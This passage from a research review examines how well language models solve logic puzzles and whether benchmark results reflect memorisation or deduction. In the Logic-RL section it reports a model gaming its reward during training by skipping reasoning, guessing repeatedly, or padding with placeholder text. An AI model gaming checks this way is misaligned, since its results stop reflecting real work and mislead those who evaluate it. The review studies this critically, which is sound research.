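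*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, drawn from a collection of 62,231. The puzzles come from a Japanese community site whose members consider it bad manners to post solutions, so the answers are unlikely to be in training data. A SAT solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The benchmark's software can check an unfinished board and report which rule a move broke and where, such as a repeated number in a sudoku row.

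This allowed Waugh to test models in two modes. In the direct mode, a model had to write out the whole solution at once. In the step-by-step mode, it could make a move, ask for a check, correct itself and continue, typically for about 29 turns and in one case for more than 1,200.

| Model | Direct, 300 puzzles | Step by step, 30 or 60 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 27.0% | 56.0% |
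| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking | 0.3% | 30.0% |

The two columns mostly cover different puzzles. Nearly all the models attempted only 30 puzzles, of four kinds, step by step, while the top three attempted a larger set. GPT-5.2 rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the 84 puzzles it tried in both modes. On the same puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%, a difference of about four puzzles that could easily be due to chance. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 percentage points on the 30 puzzles it tried in both modes.

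The checker does not reveal the solution, but it points out mistakes that the model would otherwise have to notice itself. The gains are therefore evidence that models often fail on these puzzles because they do not catch a bad move, and that they can recover once told about it. The gains give no reason to think that models deduce better unaided than their direct scores suggest.

Waugh also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at the highest reasoning effort as it did with none. The increase, from one puzzle to 81 out of 300, is real, but the multiple means little because the baseline is a single puzzle. Solution length was again a poor measure of difficulty. The number of moves explained about 9% of the variation in difficulty, while a measure of how far the solution could be compressed explained 39%. Solutions with a repeating pattern are easier to find.

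### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles pass a certain size. It tested the models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

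These puzzles differ from the others in this section because an answer is a list of moves. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The main models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point they began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

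Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. First, the River Crossing tests with six or more pairs used a three-person boat, which makes the puzzles unsolvable. Second, long lists of moves might not fit in the output, and some replies ended with a remark that the rest would be too long. Third, models did very well on the Tower of Hanoi, even with 15 disks, when asked for a program that solves it instead of a list of moves.

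The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the affected puzzle sizes from their revised paper. They answered that the models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with three pairs and also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

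Here too, puzzle size was the wrong measure of difficulty. A hundred pairs are easy to get across by repeating a simple procedure in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back to fetch another. Every pair stays together, so no rule is broken, and the whole crossing takes 197 trips. No such procedure works for five pairs with a boat that holds three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on that case.

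The argument about output limits is mostly wrong. Lawsen's corrected estimate is about ten tokens per move, so an 8-disk solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Solutions would fit within that limit until about 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that the failures came earlier and argues that the models chose to stop. This explains answers that break off, but not answers with illegal moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

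Small errors could add up to a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

A constant rate of error would look like the reported collapse without any change in the model's ability, but it can't fully explain it. It would put the first mistake at about the same point in a 12-disk puzzle as in a 10-disk one, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off, and it failed at about the same sizes. Larger puzzles therefore seem to have made each move less reliable, perhaps because the model has more disks to keep track of.

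The program Lawsen asked for is a textbook exercise, so a model can recite it from memory. The models' success in writing it shows that they knew the method, which nobody had doubted after the experiment in which the prompt included the algorithm.

Reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out long procedures by hand, even when they knew the procedure and were well within their length limits. This matters for logic puzzles because supposition is also a long procedure. But the Tower of Hanoi takes no deduction once the solver knows the method, and a stronger model solved River Crossing in a later test that used solvable puzzles. The evidence supports this narrower finding, but not the suggestion by Shojaee and colleagues that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

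### The newest scores

By 2026, several of these tests no longer distinguished the leading models. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran three models at their highest reasoning effort on 200 examples from each of seven published tests. The table shows three of these tests and the new one they built.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest (Knights and Knaves) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
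| *SATBench* | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| *ZebraLogic* | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| HyperLogic-Base | 77.6% | 45.6% | 51.8% |

Mondorf and Plank's TruthQuest is now solved, though Llama 3 70B averaged only about 17% on it in 2024. Wei and colleagues' 2025 conclusion that models struggle with search-based logical reasoning no longer holds for puzzles of the size they used.

*HyperLogic* traces part of this success to how designers build such tests. They start from a formula and turn it into text, so the text translates neatly back into a formula. *HyperLogic* starts from text instead. Students with some training in logic wrote short situations in Chinese, and AI agents rewrote them to be harder. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then separately translated each problem into a program, and logic solvers computed the answers. The researchers released a problem only if both programs, after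 corrections supervised by a human expert, gave the same answers.

The 195 problems in the Base set average about 3,300 Chinese characters and 4.7 questions each. A model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every question correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 77.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 74.2% and Kimi K3 with 57.9%. The top two models also helped produce the answer key, so a misreading that they shared and the expert missed would count in their favour. This could explain some of their lead of at least 16 points over Kimi K3, but it is hard to say how much.

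For every model, at least half of the errors came from listing the possibilities incorrectly, and most models left out valid cases far more often than they added invalid ones. Misread rules accounted for 12% to 26% of errors. These models can mostly work out what the rules mean, but they drop possibilities too early, much as the weaker models in the 2-SAT study stopped searching too soon.

The Hard set has 100 longer problems with far more combinations to track. No model solved more than 16% of them without tools. All seven models improved by 17 to 40 points when given a sandbox where they could write and run code, and Claude Opus 5 reached 55.7%. Adding a library for writing down logical rules raised its score only slightly, to 57.0%, and lowered the scores of two other models. With a sandbox, models had the most trouble with Hard problems that required finding a smallest set of rules that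 together cause a contradiction. They solved only 15.3% of these, even though they could run a solver, because they had to show both that the chosen rules conflict and that every one of them is needed.

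## Tests that alter familiar puzzles

If a model solves a puzzle but fails a version that needs the same reasoning, it may have recalled the first answer or applied a template that happened to fit. Researchers therefore change familiar puzzles slightly and compare the model's scores on the two versions. The comparison is fair only if the altered puzzle is no harder than the original and the model fails it more often than random errors would explain, and few of these tests meet both conditions.

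### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues measure memorisation with a single number:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its consistency ratio is 50/80 = 0.625, so its score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.30. This is the share of all puzzles that the model solved before the change but not after it. A low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

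The generator described earlier makes six altered versions of each puzzle.

| Change | Example | Effect on the solution |
|---|---|---|
| New statement for one character | "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave" becomes "If Oliver is a knight then Jacob is a knight" | different |
| One changed claim within a statement | The same statement becomes "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight" | different |
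| Unusual names | Zephyr, Elowen, Caspian | same |
| Other names for the roles | saints and sinners, angels and devils | same |
| Statements in a different order | Jacob speaks before Oliver | same |
| Swapped roles | knaves tell the truth and knights lie | same, but with the two words swapped |

To study memorisation in a controlled setting, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on Knights and Knaves puzzles, then altered the puzzles the models had trained on. With eight characters, the memorisation score was about 0.5 under several changes. Changes to the logic raised the score more than changes to the wording, except for swapping the roles.

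### Random mistakes also raise the score

Suppose a model has a sound method and has never seen any of the puzzles, but makes random errors on 20% of them. It solves 80% of the originals and 80% of the altered versions. Its consistency ratio is 0.80, so its score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.16, even though it has memorised nothing.

| Accuracy of a model that only makes random slips | Score with one altered version each |
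|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.16 |

The score also depends on the number of altered versions. If a puzzle counted as consistent only when the model solved all six versions, the 80% model would score 0.59.

When each puzzle has one altered version, random errors alone cannot push the score above 0.25, because p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of solving a puzzle, is largest when p is one half. A score of about 0.5 therefore means the altered puzzles were harder for the fine-tuned models than the originals. Without a control, a score below 0.25 could reflect either random errors or a real difference in difficulty.

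One control is to count the puzzles a model gains after the change as well as those it loses, because the formula counts only the losses. Out of 100 puzzles, the model that makes random errors loses 16 of the 80 it had solved but gains 16 of the 20 it had failed. A model that has memorised answers loses many puzzles and gains few. The net loss, which is the difference between the two accuracies, is zero for the first model and large for the second.

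Another control is to alter puzzles that the model has not trained on. Xie and colleagues did this with their test set. The fine-tuned models generally failed the altered versions of a larger share of the puzzles they had solved in the training set than in the test set. Random slips would produce the opposite pattern, because the models were more accurate on the training set. This comparison is better evidence of memorisation than the score itself, and the gap between the two sets is a fairer estimate of how much the models memorised.

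The score can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a model solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails the altered versions of 80% of those, it scores 0.32. If it later solves all the training puzzles but fails half of the altered versions, it scores 0.50. Xie and colleagues saw both consistency and the score rise during fine-tuning.

They also applied the score to single puzzles, labelling a solved puzzle as reasoned if the model still solved its altered version and as memorised if not. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from features such as word counts and length. Given one three-character puzzle of each kind, the classifier told them apart about 63% of the time when GPT-4o mini had trained on answers alone, and 79% when it had trained on worked steps. Random labels would give 50%, so these labels carry some information. But the classifier may partly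 have picked out the harder puzzles, whose altered versions a model is more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Knights who lie

The fine-tuned models' accuracy was nearly zero when knaves told the truth and knights lied. This is worse than guessing, so the models must have been making the same mistake consistently.

In the original puzzle, Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. In the swapped version, Oliver still tells the truth, so the correct answer is that Oliver is a knave and Jacob is a knight. A model that recalls the original answer gets both roles wrong. So does a model that correctly works out who is lying but then calls the honest person a knight, as in the original puzzle. Exact-match scoring gives both models zero.

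The memorisation score can't distinguish recalled answers from a habit of using the usual role labels either. When the consistency ratio is zero, the score equals the accuracy on the unaltered puzzles. Llama 3 8B's score of about 0.80 under swapped roles therefore means only that it had solved about 80% of its training puzzles before the swap. New puzzles with swapped roles would be more informative, because a model that merely recalls old answers would have none to recall, while a model with the habit would still get the labels backwards.

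Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignore the new rule because they are biased towards seeing knights as good and truthful. They call this change "somewhat adversarial" and base their main conclusions on their other changes to the puzzles. Fine-tuning probably strengthened the bias, since knights told the truth in every training puzzle. The result is good evidence that a strong association can override an explicit instruction, but it does little to show that the models cannot deduce.

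### New words for the same roles

Mondorf and Plank replaced "knights" and "knaves" with the invented words "jabbas" and "tettes", which removes the association instead of reversing it, and found no substantial effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that the labels don't matter, because all their models except Llama 3 70B already scored close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

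Scholz found that Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better overall with "knight" and "knave" than with random job titles. Neither study found evidence that models depended on the traditional names. Both used newly generated puzzles, though, so the models had no memorized answers for the names to trigger.

### Disguised grid puzzles

Famous puzzles are a better place to look for memorized answers. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) disguised two zebra puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", whose solutions appear on many web pages. Both have five houses and five categories, such as drinks and pets. The researchers turned each clue into symbolic form, so that "the dog-owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then filled in new words without changing the logic. Some versions replaced one to five categories, for example using hobbies instead of drinks. Others kept the categories but replaced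 every item within them, so that the yellow house became azure.

Each answer's score was the share of the grid's cells that were correct, so random placement gets 20%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as more categories or items were replaced, and were close to 20% when all five categories or all the items were new. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the test, did well with up to two new categories and became erratic after that. On the Zebra puzzle, only R1 still scored significantly better than random placement with more than two new categories.

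Disguising a puzzle this way makes it no harder to solve by deduction, since the logic is the same whether a house is yellow or azure. Beyer and Reed also generated thousands of new puzzles, and the open models did about as well on the disguised classics as on new puzzles of the same size. Even the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, filled in only 34% of the cells correctly on new puzzles of that size. The open models' better results on the original Einstein puzzle therefore probably came from having seen it before.

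R1's mistakes support the same conclusion. When only some categories were new, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its errors in the changed ones. Deduction would not produce that pattern, because the rows depend on one another and must be solved together.

The models could still do some deduction on the disguised versions. When Beyer and Reed asked for one item's position at a time, every model they tested this way correctly placed the items from the first two steps of the published solution, in all versions. From the third step on, even the larger models did much worse on the disguised puzzles. They could apparently use the first clues but not a long chain of them, and relied on memory for the later steps of the originals.

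The test has only two original puzzles, with three disguised versions of each kind, so a single result can be misleading. For example, R1's fairly good average on the Einstein puzzle with new items came from one success and two failures. The models tested are also old. *HyperLogic* reports near-perfect scores for 2026 models on generated zebra puzzles, which they could not have achieved by recalling two famous puzzles.

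### Puzzles about what other people know

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue in *Beyond Memorization* that memorisation is the extreme case of pattern-based reasoning. If a problem is identical to one the model has seen, matching it to a template amounts to recalling the answer. On this view, a model can pass every test that changes names and stories without deducing anything.

Some of these tests use puzzles about knowledge. In the best known, several children have been playing in the mud, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks them in repeated rounds whether they know their own state. In a version about gymnasts, each of ten athletes knows which of the others reached the final but not whether they did. The coach says that at least one of them did. You know of one finalist, who said in round 1 that they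 knew their own result. If you had also been a finalist, that gymnast would have known about you and could not have been sure of their own result. So you are not in the final.

Gabay and colleagues wrote 100 such problems in which everyone sees everyone else, and 100 in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. They told each problem as seven different stories, three classic and four new, which gives 1,400 puzzles. The model plays one of ten people and has to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". It answers in the first round in which that person can work out the answer, so "I don't know" is always wrong.

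Five of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, scored between 46% and 52% on the easiest version. Guessing "Yes" or "No" would give about the same score, and the researchers left these models out of the main comparison. The prompt required the answer before the explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning had to answer before working anything out. Opus 4.6 probably ran without extended thinking, in which case its score reflects the format more than its ability.

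For the other four models, the table gives macro F1, an average of how well a model does on the "Yes" puzzles and the "No" puzzles. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

| Model | Everyone visible, classic stories | Everyone visible, new stories | Some visible, classic stories | Some visible, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
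| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

New stories made almost no difference when people could see everyone else, but every model did far worse when people saw only some of the others. Scores well below 0.5 probably mean that a model often answered "I don't know", which scores zero, while a guess is right half the time. Differences between models in the last two columns may therefore partly reflect how often they guessed. GPT-5 did better on the new stories and GPT-5 nano on the classics. Gabay and colleagues suggest that classic stories help some models and mislead others.

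The puzzles with full visibility are easier than they look, because one rule solves all 100 of them. In the round that the model has to answer, the right answer is "Yes" if nobody has yet said that they know, and "No" if somebody has. Near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can track what other people know. The rule also explains why the stories didn't matter.

No such rule exists with partial visibility. In these puzzles, the coach announces that at least eight of the ten people are finalists, which leaves 56 possible combinations. The solver has to work out who would have known their own status in each combination, discard the combinations that don't match what people said, and repeat this for a second round.

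This task may simply be harder, which would also explain the drop. Gabay and colleagues argue that solving from first principles takes the same procedure in both versions, so a model that really used it should be able to solve both. The number of combinations partly supports their argument. With full visibility and an announcement of "at least one", the procedure starts from 1,023 combinations, many more than 56. Checking them one by one would have been laborious, so the models almost certainly used a shorter method on those puzzles.

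But a valid shortcut still counts as deduction. The drop shows that the models' method for the familiar version does not carry over to the new one, but it doesn't show that they were matching templates without understanding why the rule works. Puzzles with partial visibility that need only a few steps would help to settle this, because difficulty would be a poor explanation if models failed those too.

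### Puzzles made easy

If an altered puzzle is easier than the original, added difficulty cannot explain a model's failure on it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with small edits. They call the edited versions "unpuzzles".

In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. To end with one colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is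 no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

The models, including reasoning models such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the unpuzzles, often because they reused steps from the solutions to the harder originals.

To check whether the models were just bad at easy problems of this kind, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two clubs meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on the rewritten versions than on the unpuzzles, so the famous wording must have caused at least part of the failure.

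This test has the cleanest design of those that alter familiar puzzles, since neither greater difficulty nor random errors can explain the gap. It also shows that failing an altered puzzle doesn't prove a model is unable to do the reasoning. The models did the reasoning when nothing in the wording resembled the original, so memory interfered with an ability they had.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to riddles. It pairs each of 30 riddles with an altered version that removes the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models each answered all 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

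The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, which had no trick. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles.

The researchers also measured how well each model had memorized the originals. They gave it the first 40% of each riddle's words, asked it to continue word for word, and counted how many riddles it reproduced almost exactly.

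| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick | Recalled almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Across all nine models, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is direct evidence that memory helped with the originals and hurt with the altered ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, and its score fell only 10 points on the altered versions, compared with 63 for Claude. A model can therefore remember a riddle without repeating the old answer, and the Gemini result doesn't fit Fascendini and colleagues' conclusion that current models lack this kind of flexibility.

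None of the models ran with extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore reflect only first responses and don't show how much the gap would shrink if models had time to check the wording. The failures of o1 and o3 on unpuzzles suggest that it would not disappear.

Some altered riddles are also odd questions. One is "I have cities, houses, forests, trees, water, and fish. What am I?" The intended answer is "Earth", but a reader could fairly wonder why anyone would ask. Others end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. People mostly took the same odd wording literally, so the wording cannot fully explain the models' errors.

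### Puzzles newer than the training data

Researchers can test a model on puzzles written after its training data ended, instead of altering old ones. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 dated puzzles, including riddles, ciphers, wordplay and logic problems, from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where members post puzzles for one another and mark the correct answer. Six of the nine models tested had training data that ended before May 2026, so puzzles posted after that cannot have been in it.

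The main test has 255 puzzles, of which 56 date from May or June 2026.

| Model | Posted by 2020 | Posted from May 2026 | Drop in points | New puzzles possibly in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 | no |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 | no |
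| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 | no |

Every model did worse on the new puzzles. This could mean that models had seen some of the old puzzles with their answers, or that recent puzzles are harder. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell which. The standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and only the drops for Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are more than twice their standard error.

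The last column allows a rough test of whether contamination caused the drops. If it did, models whose training data ran into June 2026 should have lost less, because they may have seen some of the new puzzles too. They lost more, about 15 points on average compared with 11 for the others. This is weak evidence, because one group has only three models, but it suggests that the drops came from harder puzzles rather than contamination. A longer run of Claude Sonnet 5 also supports this explanation. The model scored 52.6% on puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% on those from 2021 to 2024, although all of these puzzles were published before its training data ended.

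A separate test with 100 picture puzzles found no sign of recall either. Sharma and colleagues removed the pictures, leaving only the text. A model that had memorised the answers could still have given them for old puzzles, but GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier, compared with 31.6% of those from after its training data ended. The newer group has only 20 puzzles, so a small effect of memory would not show up.

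## Training experiments on logic puzzles

Outsiders rarely know which puzzles a language model saw in its original training, so they can't be sure whether it solved a puzzle or remembered the answer. Training experiments reduce this doubt. Researchers generate puzzles, train an existing model on some of them and test it on the rest, so they know what it practised and how well it did before this training. They can also change one feature of the training, such as the answers or the written steps, to see how the scores change.

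Fine-tuning trains a model on puzzles with finished answers, so that it learns to produce similar text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers it writes itself.

### Fine-tuning on answers and on worked steps

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini for each puzzle size, using the training sets described earlier, which usually had 1,000 puzzles. They trained Llama 3 8B for 50 passes through its puzzles and GPT-4o mini, which cost more to train, for five.

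Some copies trained on puzzles with only the solution. Others also got worked steps, which a program wrote by the method of supposition. In one puzzle, David says that Aurora is a knave and Isabella is a knight, and Aurora says that David is a knight. The program first supposes that David is a knight. Aurora must then be a knave, because David's statement is true, but her own statement would also be true, which is a contradiction. So David is a knave, which makes Aurora's statement false and Aurora a knave too. The program works through the other three characters the same way.

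GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles, whether it was trained on worked steps or only on answers, and its accuracy on new puzzles also rose. Worked steps helped it more than answers alone, especially with a larger training set. Llama 3 8B had trouble learning from the steps, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its small size.

The result for training on answers alone is more surprising, because a person who saw only solutions would have a hard time working out the method. The model also had to answer without writing any steps, so any reasoning it did had to happen inside the network.

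Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on all the other sizes, though by less on puzzles with seven or eight characters. Xie and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-character puzzles paired only with their answers. Its accuracy on new eight-character puzzles rose from near zero to 52%, compared with 0.4% for guessing. There are far too many possible puzzles of that size for recall to explain this.

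After the same training, Llama 3 8B solved 87% of three-character puzzles, which it had not practised, up from close to zero. Guessing would score 12.5%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of the gain came from learning the format. But learning the format and then guessing would not explain most of the gain.

Training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with worked steps also caused GPT-4o mini to fail on some two-character puzzles. In one, Logan says "Logan is a knight" and Olivia says that if she is a knight, then Logan is one. The model supposed that both were knights and found no contradiction, which solves the puzzle. Instead of stopping, it kept repeating that it had found no contradiction and never reached a conclusion. Every solution it trained on covered eight characters, so it probably learned how long a solution should be as well as how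 to construct one.

### Wrong answers and damaged steps

To find out what the models learned from answers, Xie and colleagues made every training answer wrong by switching the types of a random number of characters, at least one, in each puzzle. Llama 3 8B still improved on new puzzles, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the characters whose types were still right.

This explanation is doubtful. If the program is equally likely to switch any number of characters, from one to all of them, wrong types outnumber right ones at every puzzle size. With five characters, it switches three on average, so 60% of the types are wrong. The most common training answer for these puzzles switches all five characters. It occurs in one puzzle out of five, while any other particular wrong answer occurs in at most one out of 25. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would call every knight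 a knave and every knave a knight, and would score zero.

It is unclear what Llama 3 8B did learn. It may have learned the answer format, but the main test included a solved example in the prompt, which should have shown the format to the untrained model too.

GPT-4o mini's results were less surprising. Training on five-character puzzles with only wrong answers did not help it, and made it worse on smaller puzzles. It improved when at most half of the answers were wrong, which is expected because the correct answer is then by far the most common.

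In another experiment, Xie and colleagues damaged the worked steps but left the final answers unchanged. They either shuffled the steps or replaced one with a step from a different puzzle, adjusting the names. GPT-4o mini improved on new puzzles even when every training example was damaged, but it learned more slowly than with intact steps and ended with a lower score. Shuffling the steps did more harm than replacing one.

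The damaged examples may still have helped because they included the correct answers, which had helped on their own. The harm from shuffling is more informative because a shuffled solution contains the same sentences as the original, so the model must have been learning something from their order.

### Did memorisation and reasoning grow together?

Xie and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason while they memorised. As training went on, the models solved more of both their training puzzles and new ones, and their memorisation score rose. Random mistakes can also raise that score, as the previous section explained, so the improvement on new puzzles is the better-supported part of the finding. A later section covers the team's probes of Llama 3 8B's internal activations, which are also relevant to this conclusion.

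But better scores on new puzzles don't show which method the models learned. The fine-tuned models never reached 100%, and Xie and colleagues ask in an appendix whether the models had learned "shortcut rules" that solve only some puzzles. The training and test puzzles came from the same generator with the same settings, so a shortcut that worked on one set would work on the other, and often on puzzles of other sizes too.

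In the David and Aurora puzzle mentioned earlier, starting with Isabella is a shortcut that lets a solver identify all five characters without making a supposition. Isabella's statement is always false, so she is a knave. Alexander calls her a knight, so he is a knave. David's statement also requires her to be a knight, so he is a knave, and so is Aurora, who vouched for him. Zoey says that Aurora is a knave if and only if Isabella is a knight. Aurora is a knave but Isabella isn't a knight, so Zoey is a knave too.

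Each of these steps is valid, so a model that follows them is deducing, but it would still fail on puzzles without such a starting point. The conclusion would be stronger if the gains held on puzzles that require supposition, or on statements nested more deeply than any in the training set, than if they came mainly from puzzles like this one.

### Reinforcement learning on puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, and a program then gave two rewards.

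| What the program checks | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | correct | +1 |
| | incorrect | −1 |
| Answer | every character right | +2 |
| | at least one character wrong | −1.5 |
| | missing or unreadable | −2 |

The program does not check whether the reasoning is valid. Under early versions of the rules, the model earned rewards without reasoning properly by skipping the reasoning, guessing repeatedly, or filling the reasoning section with placeholder text from the prompt. The researchers tightened the rules until these tricks stopped working, for example by requiring each marker to appear exactly once and in the right order.

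| Characters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 40% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| After training | 99% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 80% | 67% |

The model was not trained on puzzles with two or eight characters, so its 67% score at eight is evidence that it learned something that extends to larger puzzles. It also beat DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, at every size up to six characters.

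During the first 1,000 training steps, the average reply grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. The extra length probably did not cause the gains. In a side experiment, one model improved while its replies became shorter, and another wrote longer replies without improving. Some checking and exploring appeared by the tenth step, so training probably strengthened habits the model already had.

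*Logic-RL* also argues that fine-tuning makes models memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. The fine-tuned model was trained on the shortest correct replies that the same model gave before training. It improved only slightly on new puzzles, and its memorisation score rose quickly. The reinforcement-learning model did much better on new puzzles, with little or no rise in its memorisation score.

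This comparison is too narrow to support such a general claim. The untrained model solved only 19% of the puzzles on average, and the shortest correct replies from such a weak model are poor training data because some are probably lucky guesses. By contrast, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions from an exact solver, and those models did generalise to new puzzles.

Other researchers have repeated the puzzle result. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) trained a similar 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles with three to seven characters. With rewards for format and final answers only, the model solved 94% of the eight-character puzzles, compared with 67% in *Logic-RL*.

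### Does the practice help with mathematics?

The best-known claim in *Logic-RL* is that training on puzzles improved the model's scores by 125% on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, and the text doesn't give the underlying scores, so the 125% could describe a rise from 4% to 9% or from 40% to 90%.

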